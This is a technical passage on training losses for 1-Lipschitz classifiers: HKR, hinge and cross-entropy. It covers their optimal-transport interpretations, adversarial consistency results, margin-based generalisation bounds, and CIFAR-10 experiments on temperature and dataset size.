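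The choice between these formulas also matters when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose that 90% of examples have label +1 and f is a large constant c. Averaged over examples, the plain term contributes -0.8c and the hinge term about 0.1αc. If α is below 8, the loss decreases without bound as c grows, so a classifier can keep lowering it by labeling every example +1 with larger and larger scores. The original formula avoids this because it uses the difference between class averages, where a constant cancels out.

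With that formula, Serrurier and colleagues proved that a minimiser exists for every α above zero if the inputs come from a bounded set. The proof follows the same steps as the one for cross-entropy under a Lipschitz constraint, and the hinge term rules out functions whose scores are all very large and of the same sign.

Without the Lipschitz constraint, training with the HKR loss diverges. On the two examples x = 1 and x = -1, with labels +1 and -1, the classifier f(x) = Wx has an HKR loss of -W for every W above the margin m. Raising W from 10 to 100 lowers the loss from -10 to -100 without moving the decision boundary. Unlike cross-entropy, the unconstrained HKR loss has no lower bound, and the slope of each example's loss with respect to yf(x) is always at least 1 in magnitude, so training keeps increasing W.

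The limit on the Lipschitz constant can be any finite L > 0. If f = L g, where g is 1-Lipschitz, the loss on f with target margin m equals L times the loss on g with target margin m/L. Loosening the limit is therefore equivalent to using a smaller target margin with the same α.

### Transport with relaxed marginals

Serrurier and colleagues also proved that minimising HKR is still the dual of an optimal transport problem. The key is that max(0, m - s) is the largest value of w(m - s) for any weight w between 0 and 1. The hinge term therefore acts like an adversary who can raise the weight of each example from 1 to anything up to 1 + α. For balanced classes, the corresponding transport problem is to minimise

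the integral of (‖x - z‖ - 2m) dπ, plus 2m,

over plans that carry between 1 and 1 + α times the original probability at every point. The minimum equals -2 times the lowest HKR loss. At α = 0 the plan has no freedom in how much it carries, and the problem reduces to W(P, Q).

Carrying one more unit of probability between x and z adds ‖x - z‖ - 2m to the total, which is negative if the two points are less than 2m apart. The plan therefore puts extra weight on close pairs from opposite classes. Those are the pairs that no 1-Lipschitz function can give score margins of m each, and they are the hardest to classify. (The theorem as printed has the opposite sign on the amount carried, which would discourage extra weight. A later proof in the same paper uses the sign given here.)

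The alternating points show the effect. The original plan pairs 0 with 3, 4 with 7 and so on, at a distance of 3. For m = 0.5 and α above 1, the best plan pairs 4 with 3, 8 with 7 and so on, at a distance of 1. The points at the two ends, 0 and 79, have no close partner, so they are paired with 3 and 76, which then carry double weight. That is why α has to be at least 1 for this plan to be allowed. For any α above 1, every minimiser of the HKR loss classifies all 40 points correctly:

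| Function on the 40 alternating points | Correct | Average signed certificate | Lowest signed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Wasserstein potential | 22 | 1.5 | -17.5 |
| HKR minimiser, m = 0.5, α above 1 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Distance to boundaries midway between neighbours | 40 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Full accuracy reduces the average certificate by more than half here. The HKR minimiser still has a slightly higher average than the function that places each boundary midway, because it shifts the outermost boundaries away from the end points and towards 3 and 76. The points at 3 and 76 already have a boundary 0.5 away on their other side, so the shift does not reduce their certificates.

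### Separated classes and tight certificates

The perfect result on these points is a special case of a theorem by Serrurier and colleagues. If the two classes are equally likely and examples from opposite classes are always more than 2m apart, the minimiser has zero hinge loss. Every example then has a score margin of at least m, so the classifier makes no errors.

The theorem is stated for every α ≥ 0, which cannot be right, because α = 0 gives the Wasserstein potential and its errors on the alternating points. The result holds only if α is large enough. For a finite training set, some finite value always suffices, but it depends on the data, and the theorem gives no way to find it. The theorem also concerns the best of all 1-Lipschitz functions, and training a particular network may not find a function close to that.

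The gap of 2m also matters. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) state a weaker condition in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, that m be less than twice the smallest distance between the classes. The earlier example of two points 2 apart with m = 2 meets this condition, but the boundary may still pass through one of the points with either HKR or hinge loss.

Another theorem is that some minimiser has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere if the optimal plan has a density. As with the Wasserstein potential, this is because the score has to fall at the maximum rate between partners. A finite training set does not satisfy the density assumption, so the argument then covers only the lines between partners. The theorem is still the theoretical case for pairing HKR with GroupSort networks, which can keep the gradient at length 1.

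When the classes are separated and the hinge loss is zero, the slope also makes the certificate exact. Take a training example x with a positive score and its partner z with a negative one. Along the line from x to z the score falls by 1 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after exactly f(x) units. The boundary is therefore no further away than f(x), and the Lipschitz limit guarantees that it is no closer. The 2022 paper concludes that

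x - f(x) ∇f(x)

is the nearest adversarial example, so an attacker needs only one gradient step to find it. That isn't a weakness, because no other attack could succeed with a smaller perturbation. Elaborate attacks gain nothing over simple ones on an exact minimiser, and the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy coincide.

### Signed distance functions

Among 1-Lipschitz functions with a given decision boundary, the signed distance function gives the largest certificates. Its value at each point is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because the values at two points on the same side differ by at most the distance between the points. If the points are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so it is at least as long as the sum of their distances to the boundary, which is the difference between their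 values.

Béthune and colleagues show that a Lipschitz constraint does not restrict the shape of the decision boundary, because nearly every two-class classifier has a signed distance function that makes the same predictions. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance function of a Koch snowflake, which has an almost fractal outline.

The signed distance function of the Bayes classifier and the Wasserstein potential are at opposite ends of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier possible for the data distribution. The Wasserstein potential has the highest mean certifiable robustness but may have very low accuracy. Nobody can directly compute the Bayes classifier's signed distance function without already knowing the Bayes classifier. HKR training needs only labels, which raises the question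 of how close its minimiser comes to that function.

Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, answer this for a problem in computer graphics, where points are labelled as inside or outside a solid object. They assume that no training points lie within m of the surface, that training points can occur everywhere else in the region, and that the hinge loss is exactly zero. Under these assumptions, the minimiser equals the true signed distance at every point more than m from the surface, and differs from it by at most 2m at points closer to the surface.

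Suppose a point lies outside the object, at distance d from the surface. Points on the far side of the empty shell have scores of at most -m, and the nearest of them is d + m from the outside point, so the score at the outside point cannot exceed d. The signed distance function reaches this limit everywhere and has zero hinge loss. The plain term rewards higher scores on correctly classified points, so the minimiser must reach the limit too.

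In practice, applying the theorem requires a large α and a small m. Coiffier and Béthune used α = 100 and m = 0.01 for objects scaled to fit in a box of width 1. Larger targets made the learned function consistently underestimate the distance, and smaller ones made training unstable.

The theorem depends on data that fill the space right up to the shell, which photographs do not. Where a wide empty region separates the classes, HKR does not determine where in that region the boundary lies. In the example with two points at 1 and -1 and m = 0.5, HKR allows the same range of intercepts as hinge loss, because shifting f raises one score margin by as much as it lowers the other. The minimiser is still the signed distance function of some boundary on that line, but the boundary need not lie near the midpoint unless the target m is close to half the distance between the points.

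### Cross-entropy as a transport problem

Cross-entropy approaches the Wasserstein objective at low temperature. Writing s = y f(x) for the score margin, its expansion for small τs is

-log σ(τs) = log 2 - τs/2 + τ²s²/8 - ...

The constant log 2 has no effect on training. When τ is small, the linear term dominates, so minimising the loss means maximising the average score margin. For balanced classes, that average is half the difference between the class averages in the dual, so that

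(4/τ) × (lowest average cross-entropy - log 2) approaches -W(P, Q)

as τ goes to zero, as Béthune and colleagues show. The argument needs a Lipschitz limit and bounded inputs, without which s could grow as fast as τ shrinks.

The quadratic term determines which shifted copy of a potential is best, a choice the linear term leaves open. Since s² = f(x)², the quadratic term penalises large scores of either sign and is smallest for the copy whose average score is zero. With balanced classes, this is the same centring that Serrurier and colleagues apply by hand. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy at very low τ should therefore behave like their centred Wasserstein classifier and make the same errors.

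At high temperature, minimising cross-entropy instead comes close to maximising the smallest certified radius in the training set, provided that the set is finite and contains no identical inputs with different labels. Some 1-Lipschitz function then separates the set. For large τ, the loss on a correctly classified example is about e^(-τs), where s is its score margin, so the example with the smallest margin dominates the sum. On the alternating points, the smallest certified radius would be close to its maximum of 0.5. If some labels are wrong, however, the function is driven to fit those too.

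Between these extremes, cross-entropy resembles a transport problem that changes during training. Its gradient weights each example by the probability the network gives to the wrong class. Béthune and colleagues show that, once the intercept balances the total weight of the two classes, this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the dual objective for two reweighted distributions, in which hard examples count for more. HKR also reweights examples, but only by 1 or 1 + α, except exactly at the target.

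### Comparing the slopes

The size of the slope at a given score margin shows how strongly each loss still acts on an example that is already correct:

| Score margin | Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | Cross-entropy, τ = 10 | Hinge, m = 0.5 | HKR, α = 10, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 2.69 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.00045 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.00000002 | 0 | 1 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the absolute sizes, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its minimiser. For the pure Wasserstein objective, the ratio between any two rows would be 1. The ratio between score margins of 0.1 and 2 is about 4 for cross-entropy at τ = 1, 11 for HKR and 130 million for cross-entropy at τ = 10. By this measure, cross-entropy at its default τ = 1 is closer to the Wasserstein objective than this version of HKR is, although HKR contains the Wasserstein term explicitly.

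In a 1-Lipschitz image classifier, score margins are often only a few tenths. At temperature τ = 1, the magnitude of the cross-entropy slope is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.43 at a margin of 0.3, so a barely correct example has only slightly more influence on training than one with a margin of 0.3. Low accuracy in such a network may therefore come from the temperature, as Béthune and colleagues argue, and is not evidence against cross-entropy or the Lipschitz constraint.

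Adjusting the temperature can make cross-entropy behave only partly like HKR. At τ = 3.2, the cross-entropy gradient is about 11 times larger at a score margin of 0.1 than at 1, which matches HKR. But it is about 250 times larger at 0.1 than at 2, while the HKR ratio is still 11. HKR therefore continues to reward larger margins on examples that are already far from the boundary, which raises the average certificate but does little for accuracy under small perturbations.

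Each of the three losses is really a family with at least one adjustable parameter, and all three families include the Wasserstein objective as a limit:

| Loss | Approaches the Wasserstein objective when | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | τ goes to 0 | As τ grows, it maximises the smallest score margin |
| Hinge | m exceeds every attainable score margin | As m goes to 0, any function that separates the classes will do |
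| HKR | α = 0, or m exceeds every attainable score margin | As α grows, it minimises hinge loss first and maximises the average score margin second |

The entries for large m hold for balanced classes. If no example can reach the target, the hinge loss is m - y f(x) everywhere, which differs from the plain HKR term only by a constant. Serrurier and colleagues call this a weakness of hinge loss with a large target, but their own loss has the same weakness.

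An experiment that pits HKR with a well-chosen α and m against cross-entropy at τ = 1 therefore mostly measures the benefit of tuning.

### More than two classes

Serrurier and colleagues extend HKR to K classes with a one-versus-all scheme. The network outputs K scores, f₁ to f_K, each 1-Lipschitz and each trained to separate its own class from the others. The total loss is the sum of the K two-class HKR losses, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

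Béthune and colleagues apply the loss to the score margin instead. If k is the true class and R is f_k(x) minus the highest other score, their version is

-R + α max(0, m - R).

With two classes, this is the original HKR loss applied to f₁ - f₂. When each score is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is half the score margin, so the same target corresponds to half the certified radius that it does in the original loss.

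Their objection that the one-versus-all scheme "fails to yield meaningful certificates" is too strong. They object because the points where f_k is zero are not the decision boundary when the highest score decides the class. But Serrurier and colleagues prove that half the gap between the two highest scores is still a valid certified radius, however the network was trained. If training meets all the one-versus-all targets, the true class scores at least m and the others at most -m, so the certified radius is at least m.

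The objection does hold for the training objective, which is stricter than robustness requires. Suppose the true class scores -0.4 and the other two classes score -1.4 and -1.5. The prediction is correct and has a certified radius of 0.5, but with m = 0.5 and α = 10, the one-versus-all loss for the true class alone is 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.4. The version based on the score margin, with its target set to 1 to correspond to the same radius, gives a loss of -1 with no hinge penalty. Béthune and colleagues report that this version trained faster and reached higher robust accuracy in their experiments.

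## Mathematical analysis of whether a low loss means few errors under attack

Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the average loss after an attacker has moved each example by up to ε to raise the loss. The goal is to minimise the worst-case error, which is 1 minus the true robust accuracy. A loss is adversarially consistent if minimising the worst-case loss also minimises the worst-case error. Formally, for any data distribution, if the worst-case loss of a sequence of functions approaches the lowest value that any function can reach, their worst-case error must also approach its lowest possible value.

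Without an attacker, hinge loss and cross-entropy are both consistent. In 2006 Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that a convex loss φ(a), where a is the score margin, is consistent exactly when φ is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. That slope is -1 for hinge loss and -τ/2 for cross-entropy. The two losses have different guarantees, however. With hinge loss at m = 1, the excess error (the amount above the minimum) is at most the excess loss. With cross-entropy at τ = 1, it is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 1 percentage point for hinge loss and about 14 points for cross-entropy.

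### A counterexample for every convex loss

Neither loss is consistent when there is an attacker. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss of the score margin is adversarially consistent. The proof uses a single input whose label is +1 or -1 with equal probability. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a version of this example in which both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius ε.

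In that version, the input carries no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of 1/2 even without an attacker. A constant classifier still has an error of 1/2 under attack because no perturbation changes its prediction, so the lowest possible worst-case error is 1/2.

Let f_n be 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is -1/n. Every point in the ball is within ε of the centre, so the attacker can move any example with label +1 to the centre and make its score negative. Examples with label -1 already have a positive score, except one exactly at the centre, which the attacker can move away. The worst-case error is therefore 1 for every n. Every worst-case score margin is -1/n, so the worst-case loss is φ(-1/n), which tends to φ(0). No function can have a worst-case loss below φ(0), because an input with score a has an average loss over the two labels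 of (φ(a) + φ(-a))/2, which is at least φ(0) by convexity.

| Function | Worst-case hinge loss, m = 1 | Worst-case cross-entropy, τ = 1 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_n, n = 1 | 2 | 1.313 | 1 |
| f_n, n = 10 | 1.1 | 0.744 | 1 |
| f_n, n = 100 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The counterexample also works without the odd value at the centre, using the linear function x₁/n, where x₁ is the first coordinate measured from the centre. This function's boundary cuts the ball in half, and the attacker can push almost every point across it. The function is 1-Lipschitz, so the counterexample extends to the HKR loss, which is also convex.

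Some earlier negative results depended on counting a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object to this convention, which Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) and Awasthi and colleagues (2021) used. Under it, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because a score of zero minimises the loss on an input with evenly split labels. The functions f_n never give a score of zero, so this problem does not arise with them.

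### Which losses pass

Meunier and colleagues studied calibration, which is consistency restricted to distributions concentrated on a single input with a random label. In ordinary classification the two properties are equivalent, because the best score at each input can be chosen separately. This reasoning fails under attack, because the score at one point can affect the worst-case loss of many nearby examples. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it is not obviously sufficient. Meunier and colleagues proved that certain non-convex losses are calibrated and conjectured that these losses are also consistent.

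Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, confirmed the conjecture. For continuous, non-increasing losses that tend to zero at large score margins, they proved that a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

the infimum over a of (φ(a) + φ(-a))/2 is less than φ(0).

The left side is the lowest possible average loss on an input with evenly split labels. The condition therefore requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss than a score of zero on such an input, even though the choice between the labels is arbitrary.

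| Loss | φ(0) | Infimum of (φ(a) + φ(-a))/2 | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge, m = 1, capped at 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Hinge, m = 1, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(a - 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |

Hinge loss and cross-entropy both fail because they are convex. The ordinary sigmoid loss is not convex, but it also fails. A ramp loss, which is a hinge loss with a cap, passes only if the cap is less than 2m. With a cap of 2m or more, being confidently wrong on half the examples gives a loss at least as large as giving every example a score of zero.

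Capping the hinge loss at m, which gives the ramp loss, rules out the counterexample. At m = 1, each f_n has a worst-case ramp loss of 1, while the constant function 1 has a loss of 0.5. Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that, for the ramp loss scaled so that φ(0) = 1, the excess worst-case error is at most the excess worst-case loss. This holds because the ramp loss is never less than the error and the two have the same minimum.

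### When convex losses are good enough

Frank calls the ball dataset "fairly atypical". In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Frank worked out when convex losses fail on a given distribution. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is essentially unique.

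Two best classifiers count as essentially the same if every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is also a best one. In the ball, the classifiers that always predict +1 and always predict -1 are both best. They disagree everywhere, so every classifier meets this condition, including f_n, which has an error of 1. The best classifier is therefore not unique in this sense.

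If two equally common classes on a line are normally distributed with the same variance and means 0 and 2, the best robust classifier is essentially unique when ε is less than 1, half the distance between the means. At ε = 1, the attacker can make the classes coincide by shifting both to a mean of 1, which removes all information about the label. If the classes instead have the same mean and different variances, the best robust classifier is essentially unique for every ε.

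Convex losses are not always safe when the perturbations are small compared with the separation between classes, although these examples suggest they are. Frank cites a distribution whose ordinary best classifier is unique but whose best robust classifier is not, however small ε is. The methods for checking uniqueness work mainly in one dimension, so nobody can yet apply them to a distribution of photographs.

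Frank's 2025 paper adds rates. Suppose that under some optimal attack, the probability of label +1 at each attacked input is always at least α away from 1/2. Then the excess worst-case error is at most K times the excess worst-case loss, where K depends on the loss and on α. Evaluating the formula gives these values:

| α | K for hinge loss, m = 1 | K for cross-entropy, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
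| 0.05 | 26 | 523 |

As α shrinks, K grows like 1/α for hinge loss and like 1/α² for cross-entropy. This favours hinge loss only weakly, because both values are upper bounds and whether they can be improved is an open problem. The condition also applies to the attacked data, where it is hard to check, and it can fail even when the original data has clean labels.

If the two classes are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier has a worst-case error of zero, and both losses are consistent. In fact, the bound

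worst-case error ≤ worst-case loss / φ(0)

holds for any data, because every example that the attacker can turn into an error has a worst-case loss of at least φ(0). A worst-case loss of 0.07 thus limits the worst-case error to 7% for hinge loss at m = 1 and to about 10% for cross-entropy. So a loss close to zero does mean few errors under attack, whichever of the two is used. The counterexample works only because the minimum loss there is φ(0), where the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

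In a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, the ordinary loss also bounds the worst-case error. An example that an attacker can turn into an error has a score margin of at most ε, so its hinge loss is at least m - ε and its cross-entropy is at least log(1 + e^(-τε)). Dividing the average loss by the corresponding minimum gives the bound. If every example has a score margin of 1, no attack at ε = 0.25 can cause an error. Hinge loss with m = 1 then gives a bound of 0%, and cross-entropy gives 0.06% at τ = 10 but 54% at τ = 1 for the same classifier. A high cross-entropy at the default temperature is therefore weak evidence about robustness in such a network.

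### Restricted families of models

All these consistency results allow the classifier to be any measurable function, whereas training searches a limited family, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size. This restriction can matter more than the choice of loss, even without an attacker. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that the linear classifier that minimises a convex loss can be wrong on nearly all the data while another linear classifier makes almost no errors. According to Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Ben-David's group also argued that hinge loss has the best guarantees of this kind among convex losses.

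Bao, Scott and Sugiyama found that convex losses are not calibrated for linear models under attack, and gave conditions under which non-convex losses are. Awasthi and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear families of models. They also pointed out that calibration alone does not guarantee consistency under attack, and gave extra conditions under which it does.

Zhong replaces these limiting statements with H-consistency bounds, where H is the family of models. Such a bound has the form

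excess error ≤ g(excess loss),

where g is an increasing function and both excesses are measured against the best model in H. It applies to a model whose loss is merely low, as well as to a sequence approaching the minimum.

Zhong proved that worst-case convex losses have no useful bound of this form for typical families, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Any valid g must be at least 1/2 everywhere, even at an excess loss of zero. The same holds for symmetric losses such as the sigmoid. Zhong's proof counts a score of zero as an error, a convention that Meunier and colleagues criticise. The convention makes little difference for linear models, because shrinking the weights of a classifier whose boundary passes through an input with evenly split labels gives the same conclusion for any positive excess loss.

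The ramp loss does have a useful bound. For linear models whose intercept can be at most B in absolute value, the excess worst-case error is at most

(excess ramp loss + gap) × m/min(B, m).

If B = 0.5 and m = 1, the factor is 2. If B is at least m, the factor is 1. The intercept matters because it is the entire score for an input at the origin, so a small B can stop that score from reaching the target.

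The bound's weak point is the gap, which is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single model in H can achieve and the average obtained by choosing the best model separately for each input. Nobody can estimate it from data or reduce it by training longer. Under attack it is generally positive, so the bound may stay well above zero even for the best model. Zhong also recovers bounds for the hinge and sigmoid losses when the labels are never close to evenly split, but these contain a gap too.

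The thesis also proposes smooth adversarial comp-sum losses for training. Comp-sum losses are a family that includes cross-entropy, and the adversarial versions add a smooth term designed for robustness. Zhong proves H-consistency bounds for the adversarial versions and compares them with TRADES, a well-known adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The new losses gave higher clean and empirical robust accuracy in all the settings tested, including under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. This is evidence that consistency theory can lead to better training methods, but not that cross-entropy is a bad choice, since the new losses are built from the family it belongs to.

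### Comparing two trained classifiers

Consistency concerns what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, so it does not guarantee that the classifier with the lower loss is the more robust of two. Suppose classifier A gives each of 100 examples a worst-case score margin of 0.001, while classifier B gives 99 of them a worst-case margin of -0.001 and the last one a margin of 10.

| Classifier | Worst-case error | Hinge, m = 1 | Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | Ramp, m = 1, capped at 1 |
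|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.999 |
| B | 99% | 0.991 | 0.687 | 0.990 |

All three losses are lower for B, even the ramp loss, which is adversarially consistent. This is again because of the scale of the scores. Multiplying A's scores by 10,000 would bring all three of its losses almost to zero.

Le and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. They consider an attacker who can move the whole data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, which includes the usual limit on each perturbation as a special case. They show that a loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the error itself, plus a constant that may depend on the label. No loss with a useful gradient has this form. They also prove that for cross-entropy and other losses based on the score margin, a classifier with almost 100% worst-case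 error can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with zero worst-case error.

The proof allows arbitrary scoring functions, so such extreme cases may never arise in training. But Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error. They estimated both quantities with attacks, and the pairs do not establish how common such reversals are. Still, a lower adversarial loss is weak evidence that one network is more robust than another, especially if the two were trained with different losses.

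### Finite data and real training

The counterexample usually does not apply to a finite training set. If no two examples with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, some function classifies the whole set correctly under attack, and driving either worst-case loss to zero produces such a function. Consistency does not establish whether the resulting classifier is robust on new data.

The rates are stated in terms of the excess above the minimum loss, so applying them also requires knowing that minimum. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute lower bounds on the worst-case loss of any classifier, for cross-entropy and several other losses. For a finite dataset, the calculation becomes a finite convex optimisation problem, and ignoring some interactions between classes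 reduces the computation while keeping the bound valid. If a network's worst-case cross-entropy is 0.9 and the lower bound is 0.8, for example, at most 0.1 of the loss is avoidable. The method assumes that the loss is convex in the predicted probabilities. The bound is computed over all measurable classifiers, so a real network may be unable to reach it. The paper does not prove that a loss near the bound means few errors.

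The theory also assumes an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, which real attack algorithms may miss. Even a consistent loss can be hard to train with. The ramp loss capped at m is flat below a score margin of zero, so an example that the attack has turned into an error contributes no gradient. The shifted sigmoid in the table above is never flat, but at a score margin of -5 its slope is only about -0.002, compared with -1 for hinge loss and -0.99 for cross-entropy at τ = 1. The convex losses still give badly misclassified examples large gradients, which is useful early in training, when there are many such examples.

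## Bounds and measurements of the generalisation gap

Consistency concerns the best possible loss over a whole data distribution, but training uses only a finite sample from it. The classical argument for margins in learning theory is that a classifier that separates its training examples by a wide score margin has less freedom to fit noise, so its error on new data should be closer to its training error.

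### The classical margin bound

Fix a target m in advance and draw n training examples at random. With probability at least 1 - δ, every classifier in a given family then satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with score margin below m + complexity term + sampling term.

The sampling term is about 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. The complexity term is twice the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. The proof applies this measure to a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the score margin rises from 0 to m. The ramp has a slope of magnitude 1/m, and the scores can change by at most L per unit of distance, so the complexity term grows with L/m.

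For linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most L and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity term is at most 2L/(m√n). With L = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 50,000 examples, this term is about 9 percentage points, and the sampling term adds less than 2 points at δ = 0.05. If 3% of the training examples have score margins below 0.1, the test error is at most about 14%.

The same argument applies to certified accuracy. In a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, the share of test examples without a certified radius of at least ε is at most the share of training examples with score margins below ε + m, plus the same two terms.

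The loss used in training does not appear in the bound and can affect it only through the margins it produces, relative to L. A network trained with hinge loss and one trained with cross-entropy get the same guarantee if they have the same L and the same score margins on the training set.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a version for deep networks. It replaces L with the product of the layers' largest singular values, multiplied by a correction that depends on how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix chosen in advance. The bound needs both the weight norms and the division by m. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the weight norms would fail, because a network could meet any target by inflating its scores. The review *Lipschitz Continuity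 in Deep Learning* (2026) omits the margin and describes the generalisation gap as proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which is informative only if the scale of the margins is fixed.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the ratio on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the network's Lipschitz bound kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed the growth. The raw score margins looked similar whether the network had learned the true labels or random ones. After normalisation, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, so the ratio tracks how hard a dataset is to learn.

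The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee, though, even for 1-Lipschitz networks. In a network with three orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons each, the product of the singular values is 1, but the correction is about 5,300 when the reference matrices are zero. For inputs of length 1, m = 0.2 and 50,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 119 before constants and logarithms, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

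### Guarantees for Lipschitz functions

Béthune and colleagues analyse all L-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs, without using weight matrices. They prove that the lowest training loss these functions can reach converges to their lowest expected loss on new data as the training set grows. The minimisers have bounded scores, so a finite number of functions can approximate all the relevant ones to any desired accuracy. The difference between training loss and expected loss therefore shrinks to zero uniformly over these functions.

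The theorem requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the score. Hinge loss, HKR and cross-entropy all meet this condition because their slopes are bounded, so consistency in this sense is no reason to prefer a margin-based loss.

Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee, because for any finite training set, some network has a training loss near zero and an arbitrarily large test loss. Béthune and colleagues concede that this no longer matters once the architecture's size is fixed, which weakens the contrast with ordinary practice.

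Their theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and the general rate is very slow. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of functions needed to approximate every bounded L-Lipschitz function to within η. The logarithm of that number grows like (L/η)^d, where d is the number of input values. By standard arguments, the worst-case gap then shrinks like n^(-1/d), where n is the number of training images. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so halving the gap would take 2^3072 times as many images, a factor with 925 digits.

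A second theorem by Béthune and colleagues brings the margin in directly. Their classifier predicts +1 if f(x) ≥ m and -1 if f(x) ≤ -m, and abstains otherwise. They bound its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. A 1-Lipschitz function can give two points opposite labels only if they are at least 2m apart, so the VC dimension is the number of such points that fit into the domain X. With B for the unit ball, it is at most

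(3/m)^d vol(X)/vol(B).

The dimension is infinite at m = 0. It is finite for every m above zero, so enough data will then make the training error a reliable guide to the test error.

If X is a ball of radius 1 and m = 36/255, the usual test radius on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the data needed is 21.25^3072, a number with 4,078 digits. A simple volume argument shows that at least (1/(2m))^d points fit, a number with 1,688 digits, so the proof technique is not the reason the bound is so large. A larger m would not help either. The upper bound falls to 50,000 only when m is about 2.99, but no two points in this domain are more than 2 apart, so no 1-Lipschitz function can give examples of both classes a margin above 1.

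For images, the theorem's bound doesn't support Béthune and colleagues' inference that, with an appropriate m, a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as one likes without risk of overfitting. The bound also doesn't favour hinge loss over cross-entropy, because anyone can apply a threshold of m to the scores after training with cross-entropy.

### Temperature and the amount of data

These guarantees are too weak to show how the loss affects the gap, so we have to rely on experiments. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on subsets ranging from 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They used cross-entropy at six temperatures and trained for 300 epochs in every run, without data augmentation, which would have made the dataset size ambiguous.

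Raising τ widened the gap between training and validation accuracy, and more data narrowed it again. At low τ the gap was small, but mostly because the network fitted the training data poorly too. The validation accuracies show both effects:

| τ | 2% of the data | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 38.5% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
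| 8 | 37.8% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 62.8% |

Using fifty times as much data added only 7 points at temperature τ = 0.25, but 25 points at τ = 8. The best temperature also rose with the amount of data. Compared with τ = 4, τ = 8 did worse with a tenth of the images and slightly better with all of them. Certified accuracy at 36/255 on the full set peaked at a lower temperature, τ = 2. An unconstrained network overfitted severely.

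This is direct evidence that the loss can change the gap while L stays at 1. It fits the margin bound, since cross-entropy at high τ can be low even when score margins are small, and the bound allows a large gap when margins are small relative to L. But the experiment varied only the temperature of one loss, so it does not show whether hinge loss would give a different gap at equal training accuracy.

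In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of a modified offset cross-entropy loss, which divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, the division cancels any overall scaling of the scores, so the loss does not penalise small margins. The network reached 93.2% test accuracy but 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With t = 0.1, the figures were 76.8% and 61.7%.

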